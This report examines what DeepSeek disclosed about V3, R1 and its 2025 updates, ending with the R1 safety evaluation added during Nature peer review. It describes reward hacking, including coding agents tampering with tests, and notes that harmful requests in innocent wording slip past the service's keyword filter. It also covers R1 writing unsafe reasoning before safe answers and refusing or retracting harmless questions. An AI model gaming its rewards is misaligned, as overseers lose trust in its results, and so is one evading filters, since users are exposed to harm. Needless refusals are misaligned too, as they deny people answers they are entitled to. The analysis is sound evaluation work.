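# What DeepSeek disclosed, and left out, about its models after R1

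## What developers publish with a model, and what DeepSeek published for V3 and R1

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models. These programs learn to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and further training turns them into assistants. DeepSeek became widely known for two of its models, V3, announced on 26 December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. R1 roughly equalled o1, a leading "reasoning" model from the American company OpenAI, on tests of mathematics and coding. With each model, DeepSeek published the trained parameters for anyone to download and a long paper on how it had built the model. It has released several successors since, and their documentation varies a good deal in length and content. The V3 and R1 papers are the baseline for judging that documentation, though they also had large gaps.

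### Weights, reports and cards

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion of them. A model has open weights when its developer publishes these numbers, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with its main models.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A company that hosts its model can retrain it, filter its use or shut out a user. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine, so it can't recall open weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight models, adds that other people can fine-tune such a model (train it a little further on examples of their own) until its built-in safeguards stop working. A licence can prohibit some uses, but the weights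 work just as well for someone who ignores it. The V3 licence ruled out military use, harm to minors and the generation of false information, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. R1's terms were looser and allowed free commercial and personal use, including training new models on R1's output, according to the companion article, *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. A developer therefore has to decide whether a release is safe enough before publishing it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the decision concerns fairly capable systems.

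Open weights also make a model easier to examine, because independent researchers can study and stress-test it directly, as the Centre argues in *Can open weight models ever be safe*. A researcher with the weights can count the parameters, rerun the benchmarks, and measure how often the model refuses a dangerous request. She can also try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. But she can't use the weights to reconstruct a list of the training texts or to work out how many hours of computing the training took. She also can't learn from them which dangers the developer looked for before release, or what it found. She depends on documents for that information.

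The longest of these is usually the technical report, which explains how the developer built, trained and evaluated the model. It gives other engineers enough detail to try the methods and enough figures to check against one another. A model card is a short document that comes with the weights and lists the model's main properties, uses and benchmark scores. Outsiders can rerun the benchmarks, but the card seldom explains how the developer got its scores. A system card covers safety tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to see what the developer tested, compare the results with their own, and ask whether the evidence supported the decision to release the model.

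Developers don't use these names strictly, and a technical report can perfectly well include a chapter on safety. The contents are a better guide than the title. A full public account of a model would cover six things:

- Architecture: the design of the network, including its size and how much of it works on each piece of text.
- Training data: how much text the developer used, where it came from, and how the developer filtered it.
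- Compute: the amount of calculation that training took, in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.
- Training method: the stages of training in order, with the algorithms and settings for each.
- Capability tests: scores on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and so on.
- Safety tests and risk assessment: measurements of whether the model gives harmful output or has dangerous abilities, and a judgement, based on them, of the harm a release could do and whether it is acceptable.

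The last heading covers two things, and a developer might publish only one of them. For example, it might publish a refusal rate without arguing that the rate is good enough to justify releasing weights it can't take back.

### What the V3 paper disclosed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's architecture in great detail. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network is divided into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one). V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs relatively little computation for its size. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The usual remedy is to add a penalty during training, which can reduce the model's quality. DeepSeek instead made overused experts less likely to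 be picked and underused ones more likely.

The other main technique is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced with V2. As a model writes a long answer, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. The engineer and author Sebastian Raschka explains in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that V3 compresses these results before storing them and expands them when it needs them, which requires one more matrix multiplication. Readers can check this description against the published weights and code.

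DeepSeek disclosed nearly as much about compute, at least for the final run. It trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and used 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of input the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, took 5,000. On 2,048 GPUs, the pre-training hours come to about 54 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

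The well-known cost figure of $5.576 million is the same total multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It is an estimate of what the final run would have cost on rented machines. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, but people have often quoted it as the full cost of developing V3.

DeepSeek also gave a full account of V3's training stages. It pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, then extended the input length from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000. It then fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples and finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score well. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from an internal R1-series model, before DeepSeek had released R1 to the public.

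The paper gives little detail about training data. It gives the number of tokens and states that DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code and included languages other than English and Chinese, but it names no dataset, website, publisher or licensor as a source. The gap remained in December 2025, when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models checked DeepSeek's public documents against a list of indicators for its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek met four of the fifteen indicators on how a developer acquires and processes data. It scored zero on naming its main public datasets, its web crawler, its licensors and the people who wrote data for it. Someone had asked for the crawler's name on the GitHub page of an earlier DeepSeek model, and Stanford's compilers found no reply. The compilers used everything DeepSeek had published up to then, so the zeros also apply to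 the V3 and R1 papers.

### What the R1 preprint disclosed

R1 has the same architecture as V3 and starts from the same base model, which is V3 as it stood after pre-training. DeepSeek then added post-training, and the January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is mostly about that. *DeepSeek-R1* begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. A program could check the answer against the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge because it had found that a model under long training may learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

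The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of $G$ answers to each question and compares them with one another. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, for a reward of 1 against 0 for the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less so, by maximising the average over many questions of

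$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio beyond a narrow band in one step, and the last term penalizes the updated model for moving away from a reference model. Older methods need a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which reduces the computation needed for training.

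Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. First, it fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. Second, it ran reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for staying in one language. Third, it had the resulting model write many solutions and kept the correct ones, then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 of these reasoning samples and about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other subjects. Fourth, it ran reinforcement learning again, on prompts of all kinds.

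DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which companies rarely do. This openness influenced other researchers. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researcher Huan Sun says R1 may have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to the article's publication.

The preprint still left out details that someone would need to repeat the work. It gives the formula for GRPO but no values for $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ or the group size. It reports no GPU-hours or cost, and the $5.576 million figure covers only V3, not the additional cost of R1. It gives sample counts but doesn't list where the questions came from.

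DeepSeek reported capability tests at length, by contrast. It compared R1 with V3 and with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on twenty benchmarks, in enough detail for a reader to correct the text using the table. In the text, DeepSeek calls R1's results on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions about format, "impressive", but in the table R1 scores 83.3, below the older V3's 86.1.

### Safety in the two papers

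Safety comes up twice in the V3 paper, and neither passage reports a test of V3's own answers. One is a "Safety" column in the results of RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges which of two answers is better. That score measures V3's skill as a judge, and a model that can recognise a harmful answer can still write one. The other is a mention of "constitutional AI", a method from Anthropic that uses a model's own judgements as feedback in its training. DeepSeek used it to improve answers to open-ended questions and gave no measure of harm. The paper's limitations section is about V3's hardware requirements and speed.

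The R1 preprint has somewhat more on safety. DeepSeek wrote that the final round of reinforcement learning aimed at "helpfulness and harmlessness", and that for harmlessness it assessed the whole response, including the reasoning, for risks, biases and harmful content. The only effect of this safety training reported in the preprint is on Chinese SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, where R1 scored 63.7 and V3 68.0. DeepSeek explained that R1 tended to refuse certain questions after "safety RL" and would have scored over 70 without it, a loss of more than six points. The preprint does not specify which questions R1 refused, and it has no figure for whether R1 had become less willing to help with something dangerous.

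DeepSeek released eight models with the preprint: R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller ones made by fine-tuning models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's 800,000 samples. Only R1 went through the harmlessness stage. R1-Zero's rewards covered only correctness and format, and DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the six small models, though they may have picked up some refusals from the samples or from the original Qwen and Llama models. The preprint has no safety scores for any of the eight.

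*DeepSeek LLM: Scaling Open-Source Language Models with Longtermism*, a paper on an earlier DeepSeek model, has a section headed "Safety Evaluation". For V3, the *DeepSeek-V3* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT, lists "None" under both safety evaluations by the developer and outside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The entry records what its compilers could find, and DeepSeek may have run tests that it didn't publish. One could also argue that a preprint about a training method isn't the natural place for a safety report. DeepSeek did add one to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, but the weights had been public for eight months by then.

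| | V3 paper, December 2024 | R1 preprint, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full | Full (same as V3) |
| Training data | Partial: token count and broad mix, no named sources | Partial: sample counts and how DeepSeek made them, no list of question sources |
| Compute | Full for the final run; earlier experiments left out | None |
| Training method | Full | Nearly full: algorithm, rewards and stages, but key settings missing |
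| Capability tests | Full | Full |
| Safety tests and risk assessment | None | None: harmlessness is a training aim, without safety scores |

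## Model cards in place of papers: V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.1-Terminus

Between March and September 2025, DeepSeek released four updates to V3 and R1 and wrote no technical report for any of them. Readers had to work from model cards, short news posts and a change log for the models DeepSeek sells access to. The first two updates, V3-0324 and R1-0528, are named for their release dates. V3.1 followed in August, and V3.1-Terminus, a set of fixes for it, in September.

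### V3-0324 and R1-0528

V3-0324 appeared on 24 March with 641 GB of files and an empty README, the file that normally holds the model card. The programmer Simon Willison noted this within hours in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324*. DeepSeek had not published a system card by the next day, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek upgrades V3 model with more parameters, open-source shift* (2025).

TechNode also mistakenly took the model to have grown from 671 billion parameters to 685 billion. The card DeepSeek later added described the structure as exactly the same as V3's. ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, later gave the same total of 685 billion for R1-0528 and explained that 14 billion of those parameters are in a layer for predicting several tokens at once, which the usual figure of 671 billion leaves out.

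Readers could find out much less about how DeepSeek improved the model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists gains on four benchmarks, the largest on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the score rose from 39.6 to 59.4. It also mentions better-looking web pages, better Chinese writing and more accurate calls to outside software. The Chinese blogger 苏米 (Sumi) reproduced a release note saying that V3-0324 uses the same base model as V3 and that only the post-training is new. NetEase added that the new version borrows reinforcement-learning techniques from R1, but readers had little else to explain the gains.

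DeepSeek released V3-0324 under the MIT licence, which it already used for R1, and gave the change one line in its news post of 25 March. The MIT licence places no limits on what people do with a model, so the bans in V3's original licence did not carry over. Microsoft, which offers V3-0324 to its cloud customers, wrote in its catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-V3-0324*, that it and external researchers had found DeepSeek V3 "to be less aligned", meaning less reliable in behaving as its makers and users intend.

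R1-0528 was released in a similar way on 28 May. *DeepSeek updates its R1 reasoning AI model, releases it on Hugging Face* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the repository contained weights and configuration files but no description of the model. A news report on GDN Online contrasted this launch with R1's in January, when researchers worldwide had a full paper to study.

The card came later and had one sentence on method. In it, DeepSeek credited "increased computational resources" and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" during post-training, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The second phrase could describe almost any change to a training programme. Raschka noted that DeepSeek had released no specific information on how it achieved the improvement.

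The most informative figure is the length of the model's reasoning. R1-0528 scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, up from R1's 70%, and ModelScope reported that it used about 23,000 tokens per question, up from about 12,000. The longer reasoning probably explains part of the gain. According to GDN Online, DeepSeek also announced on the Chinese platform WeChat that false or misleading output had fallen by about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising. The change log includes the claim but gives neither the figure nor a test that others could repeat.

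### What came with V3.1

DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, having outlined it earlier that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Touts Model That Outdoes Flagship in Agentic AI Step* (2025). V3.1 was a bigger change than the March and May updates. V3 answered directly and R1 reasoned at length first, while V3.1 does either on request. DeepSeek also changed the base model, which it had not done in the earlier updates.

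The card for V3.1 is the longest document of the four releases. In it, DeepSeek wrote that V3.1 has the same structure and size as V3, so the V3 paper describes nearly all of its architecture.

The V3.1 model card gives token counts for the base model's training. DeepSeek ran longer versions of the two phases that had extended V3's input length, with additional long documents. The first phase grew tenfold to 630 billion tokens, and the second grew 3.3 times to 209 billion. These figures imply that each phase used about 63 billion tokens for V3, so the total rose from about 126 billion to 839 billion, or nearly 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's news post on the release rounded the total to 840 billion and described this work as "continued pretraining".

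The phrase "original V3 base checkpoint" could refer to either of two starting points. DeepSeek may have taken the published V3 base model, which could already handle 128,000 tokens, and extended it a second time. Or it may have gone back to an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and run the longer phases in place of the old ones.

The card also names a number format, UE8M0 FP8. An FP8 number takes up only eight bits, so it covers a narrow range. To get around this, software stores a block of weights as small numbers $q_i$ with one shared scale $s$, and recovers each weight as

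$$w_i \approx s\,q_i$$

The name UE8M0 describes the scale. It is unsigned, with eight bits for the exponent and none for the digits after it, so it has to be a power of two:

$$s = 2^{\,e-127}$$

Here $e$ is a whole number from 0 to 254. A block whose ideal scale is 0.3 has to use 0.25 or 0.5 instead. This loses some precision, but a chip can multiply by a power of two very easily.

DeepSeek explained in the card that the format makes V3.1 compatible with "microscaling" formats, an industry family that shares scales in this way. In a comment under its own WeChat post, it said the format was designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reports that shares in the chip designer Cambricon then rose by the daily limit and those of the manufacturer SMIC by 14%. Neither the card nor the comment identifies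 the chips on which DeepSeek trained V3.1, and a format suited to running a model on Chinese hardware isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on such hardware.

Much of the rest is for people who want to run the model. A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it, and V3.1's template also switches the model between its two modes. If the prompt ends with the marker that opens a reasoning passage, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. If it ends with the closing marker, the model answers at once, as though it had finished reasoning. In a longer conversation, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns but keeps the closing markers.

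DeepSeek also published the format the model uses to call outside tools. The accompanying files include three sample records of the model at work, one as a coding agent and two as search agents. An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line.

V3.1's biggest gains in the seventeen-row benchmark table are in agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in public software projects, it scored 66.0, against 45.4 for V3-0324 and 44.6 for R1-0528. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 30.0, against 8.9 for R1-0528. Its reasoning scores are close to R1-0528's and sometimes slightly lower, for example 80.1 against 81.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But Willison's *DeepSeek 3.1* cites the writer Drew Breunig's observation that V3.1 matched the older scores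 on three benchmarks with 25–50% fewer tokens.

DeepSeek ran the coding-agent tests in one internal framework and the search-agent tests in another, which used a commercial search engine and a filter for web pages. It tested R1-0528's searching with a fixed workflow instead. Part of the gap on BrowseComp may therefore come from the tools around the model, and nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun the comparison exactly. The table compares V3.1 only with earlier DeepSeek models, whereas the R1 preprint also included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

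### What a reader cannot learn about V3.1

The main new feature of V3.1 is that one set of weights can answer with or without visible reasoning, but DeepSeek didn't explain in the card how it trained the model to do this. It wrote that it post-trained V3.1 on top of the new base model and that "post-training optimization" had improved its use of tools. Based on the card, DeepSeek could have trained two specialist models and then taught a third to imitate both, or mixed examples with and without reasoning from the start and run reinforcement learning in both modes, or used another method.

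The V3.1 card does not give the order of the post-training stages, the number of samples or the rules for rewards, all of which DeepSeek had set out in the R1 preprint. Other developers would have liked to know how DeepSeek combined thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, because this is hard to do well. Raschka recounts that Alibaba's Qwen team first released a model with both modes and later went back to separate ones, which were easier to develop and performed better at their respective jobs. DeepSeek moved from separate models to a combined one and apparently succeeded.

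The missing reward details also matter for safety. With R1, DeepSeek had worried that a model would learn to exploit a neural judge, and agent tasks carry a similar risk. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can learn to tamper with them. Readers can't tell whether DeepSeek rewarded V3.1's agent work using fixed rules, a judge model or both, or whether it checked for such cheating.

The card doesn't say where the "additional long documents" came from or what kind of text they were, such as novels, court filings, code repositories or scientific papers. NVIDIA hosts V3.1 on its own service, and its *DeepSeek-V3.1 Overview* (2025) lists DeepSeek's methods for collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek also didn't disclose the GPU-hours, cost or training hardware, although readers can roughly estimate the compute for that stage from its 839 billion tokens.

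The card reports no refusal rate, jailbreak test or other safety test, and it doesn't list the dangers DeepSeek looked for. Such tests could have answered at least two new questions raised by V3.1: whether the model refuses a request in one of its two modes but complies in the other, and how often it follows instructions that attackers have planted in the web pages it reads. Outside bodies later made their own measurements of R1-0528 and V3.1.

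### The fixes in V3.1-Terminus

Users had complained that V3.1 sometimes mixed Chinese into English text and produced stray characters. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus on 22 September to deal with this and to improve the coding and search agents. DeepSeek promised "no more random chars" in its English news post, but in the model card it claimed only to have reduced the problem, and in the Chinese release note it used a word that means "alleviated". The card and the Chinese note are probably more accurate. None of the three gives figures for how often the problem occurred before or after the update.

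Of the twelve benchmark scores in the card, nine rose and three fell: Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming; Aider-Polyglot, a coding test; and the Chinese version of BrowseComp, which went from 49.2 to 45.0. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 15.9 to 21.7 without tools. That is a large jump for a release that DeepSeek described as keeping the model's original capabilities, and DeepSeek did not explain it in the card. The English BrowseComp score rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but DeepSeek also changed the search agent's template and tools, so the new weights may not account for the whole increase.

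The short card does list one known fault. DeepSeek wrote that the output projection matrices, which combine the results of each attention layer's parallel parts, do not conform to the UE8M0 format, and promised to correct this in future releases. The fault could cause trouble for someone writing software that expects the format throughout, but it has no obvious bearing on how safely the model behaves. DeepSeek also published updated code for running the model.

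| | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Same as V3 | Same as V3 | Same as V3, with a new number format | Same as V3, with a format fault |
| Training data | Same base model as V3; no account of post-training data | Same base model as R1; no account of post-training data | Token counts for the extension, no sources; nothing on post-training data | Nothing new |
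| Compute | No figure | "Increased", no figure | No figure | No figure |
| Training method | New post-training, with techniques from R1 | One sentence | Extension by reference to the V3 paper; post-training not explained | Not explained |
| Capability tests | Gains over V3 | Gains over R1 | Seventeen rows, against DeepSeek's own models | Twelve rows, against V3.1 |
| Safety tests and risk assessment | No system card at release | None in the change log | None | None |

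### Does an update need a paper?

These short documents are defensible. All four models have V3's architecture, which DeepSeek had already described at length, so a new paper would have repeated most of that description. Papers also take time, and a developer that had to write one for every update would release fewer updates or release them later. DeepSeek also hadn't become more secretive about updates after R1. Its change log shows that it handled them in the same way throughout 2024, usually with a few benchmark scores. The entry for a coding model in July 2024 is a single sentence with no scores.

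The defence is strongest for V3-0324 and R1-0528. DeepSeek kept their base models and changed only the post-training, so the V3 paper still covers their architecture, pre-training and pre-training compute.

But R1 was also new post-training on V3's base model. If an unchanged architecture made a paper unnecessary, DeepSeek would not have needed to write the R1 preprint, its most influential publication. Post-training can change a model a great deal, as the twenty-point gain on AIME shows. DeepSeek provided an even clearer example in July 2026 with V4-Flash, a later model. According to the change log, the company kept the preview version's architecture and size and "only re-post-trained" it, and the result far exceeded the preview of the larger V4-Pro on agent benchmarks.

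For V3.1 the defence is weaker still, since the base model changed too. The card reasonably refers readers to the V3 paper for the method of extending the input length, which the paper describes. But it doesn't describe the contents of the 839 billion tokens that DeepSeek trained the model on after writing the paper, or how DeepSeek later trained one model to work in two modes. The V3.1 and Terminus cards both still give the V3 paper of December 2024 as the work to cite.

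DeepSeek could have filled most of these gaps briefly, on the model cards themselves. Its card for the original V3 gives the GPU-hours for the stages after pre-training and has a paragraph on how the company distilled R1's reasoning into V3. A similar paragraph on the V3.1 card could have given the order of the stages, the kinds of data and the rewards.

The reference back to V3 gives readers no safety results, because the V3 paper has no safety tests. Even thorough tests of V3 would have needed repeating, because DeepSeek changed the post-training in these updates, and that is where a model mostly learns when to refuse or comply.

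## The R1 safety report added during peer review at Nature

DeepSeek published a detailed safety report on R1, with results for V3 as well, after referees at the journal *Nature* asked for more information. Referees are outside specialists who read a submitted paper and can request changes before the editors accept it. Companies that develop language models usually post their reports online without this review, as DeepSeek had done with the R1 preprint in January 2025. The revised paper appeared on 17 September, and Scientific American described R1 as probably the first major language model to undergo peer review.

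### What DeepSeek added for the referees

The referees wanted to know more about safety, including how easily someone could make R1 unsafe. The exchange also covered a suspicion, reported in the press in January, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though its base model was trained on web text and would have taken in any AI-written text there. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works without OpenAI's examples.

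Most of the new material is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper. The supplement includes a safety report of about eleven pages, a sentence or two on the web pages and e-books used to train V3's base model, and much else that was missing from the preprint.

DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek had also assumed for V3. More than two-thirds of that went on R1-Zero. The total excludes the $5.576 million for V3, the base model, and the cost of preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

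DeepSeek also supplied the missing settings for GRPO, its reinforcement-learning algorithm. It had the model write 16 answers to each question, set $\beta$ to 0.001 and, in the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is surprisingly large. The formula limits $\rho_i$, the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one, to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, here −9 to 11. The lower limit has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, and the upper limit takes effect only when a good answer has become more than eleven times as likely. Anyone who had tried to repeat the work from the preprint with a conventional narrow range would have trained a rather different model.

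The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* also explains the safety training. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and trained a separate model to tell the two apart. This model's score served as a reward during R1's last round of reinforcement learning. The round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the final 400 to limit reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits the judge model. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid the same problem with R1-Zero. A chart in the supplement shows an example in which the score from DeepSeek's helpfulness judge keeps rising while the model gets worse at competitive programming.

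If DeepSeek kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions per step, R1 was trained on at most 12,800 questions in these 400 steps, and some of those covered reasoning and general helpfulness. This small amount of training may help explain the results below.

### The filter around DeepSeek's own service

People who use R1 through DeepSeek's website or app are using the model plus a filter, which DeepSeek calls its risk control system. It works in three steps:

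1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords on sensitive subjects. A match marks the exchange as potentially unsafe.
2. The system inserts the marked question and R1's answer into a fixed "risk review prompt" and sends it to DeepSeek-V3. V3 has to analyse whether the answer meets eleven written standards and then list the numbers of any that it breaks, or return −1 if it breaks none.
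3. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

DeepSeek printed the review prompt in full, which is unusual and helpful. Under the prompt's first standard, an answer fails if a user has tricked the model into giving unsafe content, even if the answer carries a disclaimer. Another standard covers advice on making weapons, drugs and "controlled biochemicals", and on hacking and fraud. Others cover self-harm, private data, and invented medical or legal advice.

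Some of the standards have little to do with danger. V3 must also flag profanity, predictions of a stock market crash within six months, instructions for getting around network restrictions, and answers that conflict with "relevant local policies". The system can therefore retract R1 answers that aren't harmful.

The first step of the design is weak because the software checks only the user's message for keywords. If someone asks for something dangerous in innocent words, V3 never reviews the answer. The supplement doesn't include the keyword list, and DeepSeek reported only the effect of the whole system, not how often the keyword check misses harmful exchanges.

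### Six public benchmarks

DeepSeek began with six publicly available safety benchmarks. Simple Safety Tests contains direct requests about subjects such as fraud, child abuse and suicide. BBQ tests for social bias in answers to questions. Anthropic Red Team contains prompts from people trying to make an earlier model behave badly. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. Do-Not-Answer covers twelve categories of harm, and HarmBench contains several kinds of harmful requests, including some for copyrighted text.

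With the filter on, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100, just behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (95.3) and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and OpenAI's o1 (93.6) and GPT-4o (92.2). Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* accordingly reported that DeepSeek's models had done slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard tests. But without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9, the lowest score in the table.

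The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, where it scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek gave a single score for each of the other five benchmarks and used it in both averages. Either the filter made no difference on those five or DeepSeek didn't measure them separately with and without it. The models also score similarly on those five, with averages, including R1's, between about 95.6 and 97.8.

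DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property. For example, when asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", R1 tried to supply them, and the judge marked this as unsafe. Reproducing a song is less worrying than explaining how to build a bomb, but copyright probably doesn't account for most of the failures. It is one of four areas in DeepSeek's description of HarmBench, and R1 failed 65% of the test. DeepSeek gave no breakdown that would show how many failures involved copyright.

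A row labelled "hide cot" apparently gives the scores when the judge sees only R1's final answer, without the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning R1 writes first. On that basis, R1's unfiltered HarmBench score rises from 35.0 to 58.0, so in roughly a quarter of the cases R1 gave an acceptable answer after writing something unacceptable in its reasoning. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can read that reasoning.

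When a company's filter blocked a question, DeepSeek counted the refusal as a safe response. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much harmful text reaches users, but it means R1's jump from 35.0 to 89.3 largely reflects how often the filter blocked questions. DeepSeek also used GPT-4o in place of HarmBench's usual judge, a fairly small model that had proved unreliable. This was probably an improvement, but it makes the scores hard to compare with HarmBench results published elsewhere.

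DeepSeek took the scores for four of the benchmarks from HELM, an evaluation platform at Stanford, and recorded them in April 2025. R1's weights had been public since January, so these scores can't have influenced the decision to release the weights.

### DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions

Public benchmarks differ in language, size and scoring, so DeepSeek also wrote its own. It divided unsafe content into 28 categories under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each category and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labelled every answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. A "safe" answer engages with the question and warns the user about the risks, and DeepSeek preferred such answers to plain refusals.

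Without the filter, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe (about 282 of the 1,120), the highest rate of any model in the comparison. The rate was 22.0% for GPT-4o, 17.6% for V3 without its filter, 13.8% for Qwen2.5, 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% for o1. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate fell to 8.5%, while its refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many safe answers the filter retracted. Unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points, but refusals rose by 21.7. The other 5 points must have come from answers the judge considered safe. If R1's underlying answers were about the same in both runs, nearly a quarter of the filter's retractions were unnecessary.

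DeepSeek's commentary is sometimes more favourable to R1 than its test results justify. It wrote that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers to those questions were unsafe, again the highest rate of any model tested. V3's rate was 17.3% and o1's was 12.3%. The praise makes sense only for the filtered service, where 6.6% of answers were unsafe, but DeepSeek didn't limit its claim to that service.

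DeepSeek's overall verdict also differed between the supplement and the main text. In the supplement, it put R1 without its filter in the bottom group with GPT-4o and called both "relatively unsafe". In the main text of *DeepSeek-R1*, which is all most people will read, it made the same comparison with GPT-4o but concluded that R1's inherent safety was "generally at a moderate level".

DeepSeek gave too little attention to the comparison between R1 and V3. Both models come from the same base model, so their differences come from post-training. They gave unsafe answers about equally often on discrimination (19.7% for R1, 20.3% for V3), but on harmful behaviour, which covers self-harm, threats and violations of privacy, the rate was 32.5% for R1 and 17.5% for V3. The training that made R1 better at mathematics seems to have also made it more likely to help with requests it should have declined,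 or at least failed to preserve V3's caution. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent academic study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

DeepSeek checked a sample, of unstated size, of the labels GPT-4o gave as judge and found that they agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. An error of a few points could easily change the order of R1 with its filter (8.5%), o1 (9.0%) and Claude (10.7%), especially since half the questions are translations of the other half. Such an error could hardly explain the gap between R1 with its filter and R1 without it. GPT-4o was also grading an older version of itself, which might have biased the results in that version's favour.

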